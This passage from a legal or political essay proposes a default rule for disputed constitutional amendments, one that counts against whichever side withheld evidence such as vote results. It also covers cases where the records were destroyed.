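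If doubt about an amendment persists, the enforcer must still apply either the old text or the new one. Keeping the old text is the simplest default, but it rewards supporters of the old rules for creating doubt. Switching to the new text rewards forgers in the same way. A better default would count against whichever side could have supplied the missing evidence but withheld it, as Venezuela's electoral council withheld its polling-station results. Under this rule, a president who hides the results of a vote on lengthening a five-year term would leave after five years, and one who hides the results of a vote on shortening it would leave early.

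The rule can give the wrong result if the records really burned, or if the president's opponents destroyed them to make him look guilty. In those cases neither side is withholding anything, and the enforcer should keep the old text only until officials can hold a new vote on a date fixed by the constitution. If the president prevents that vote as well, the default should count against him.
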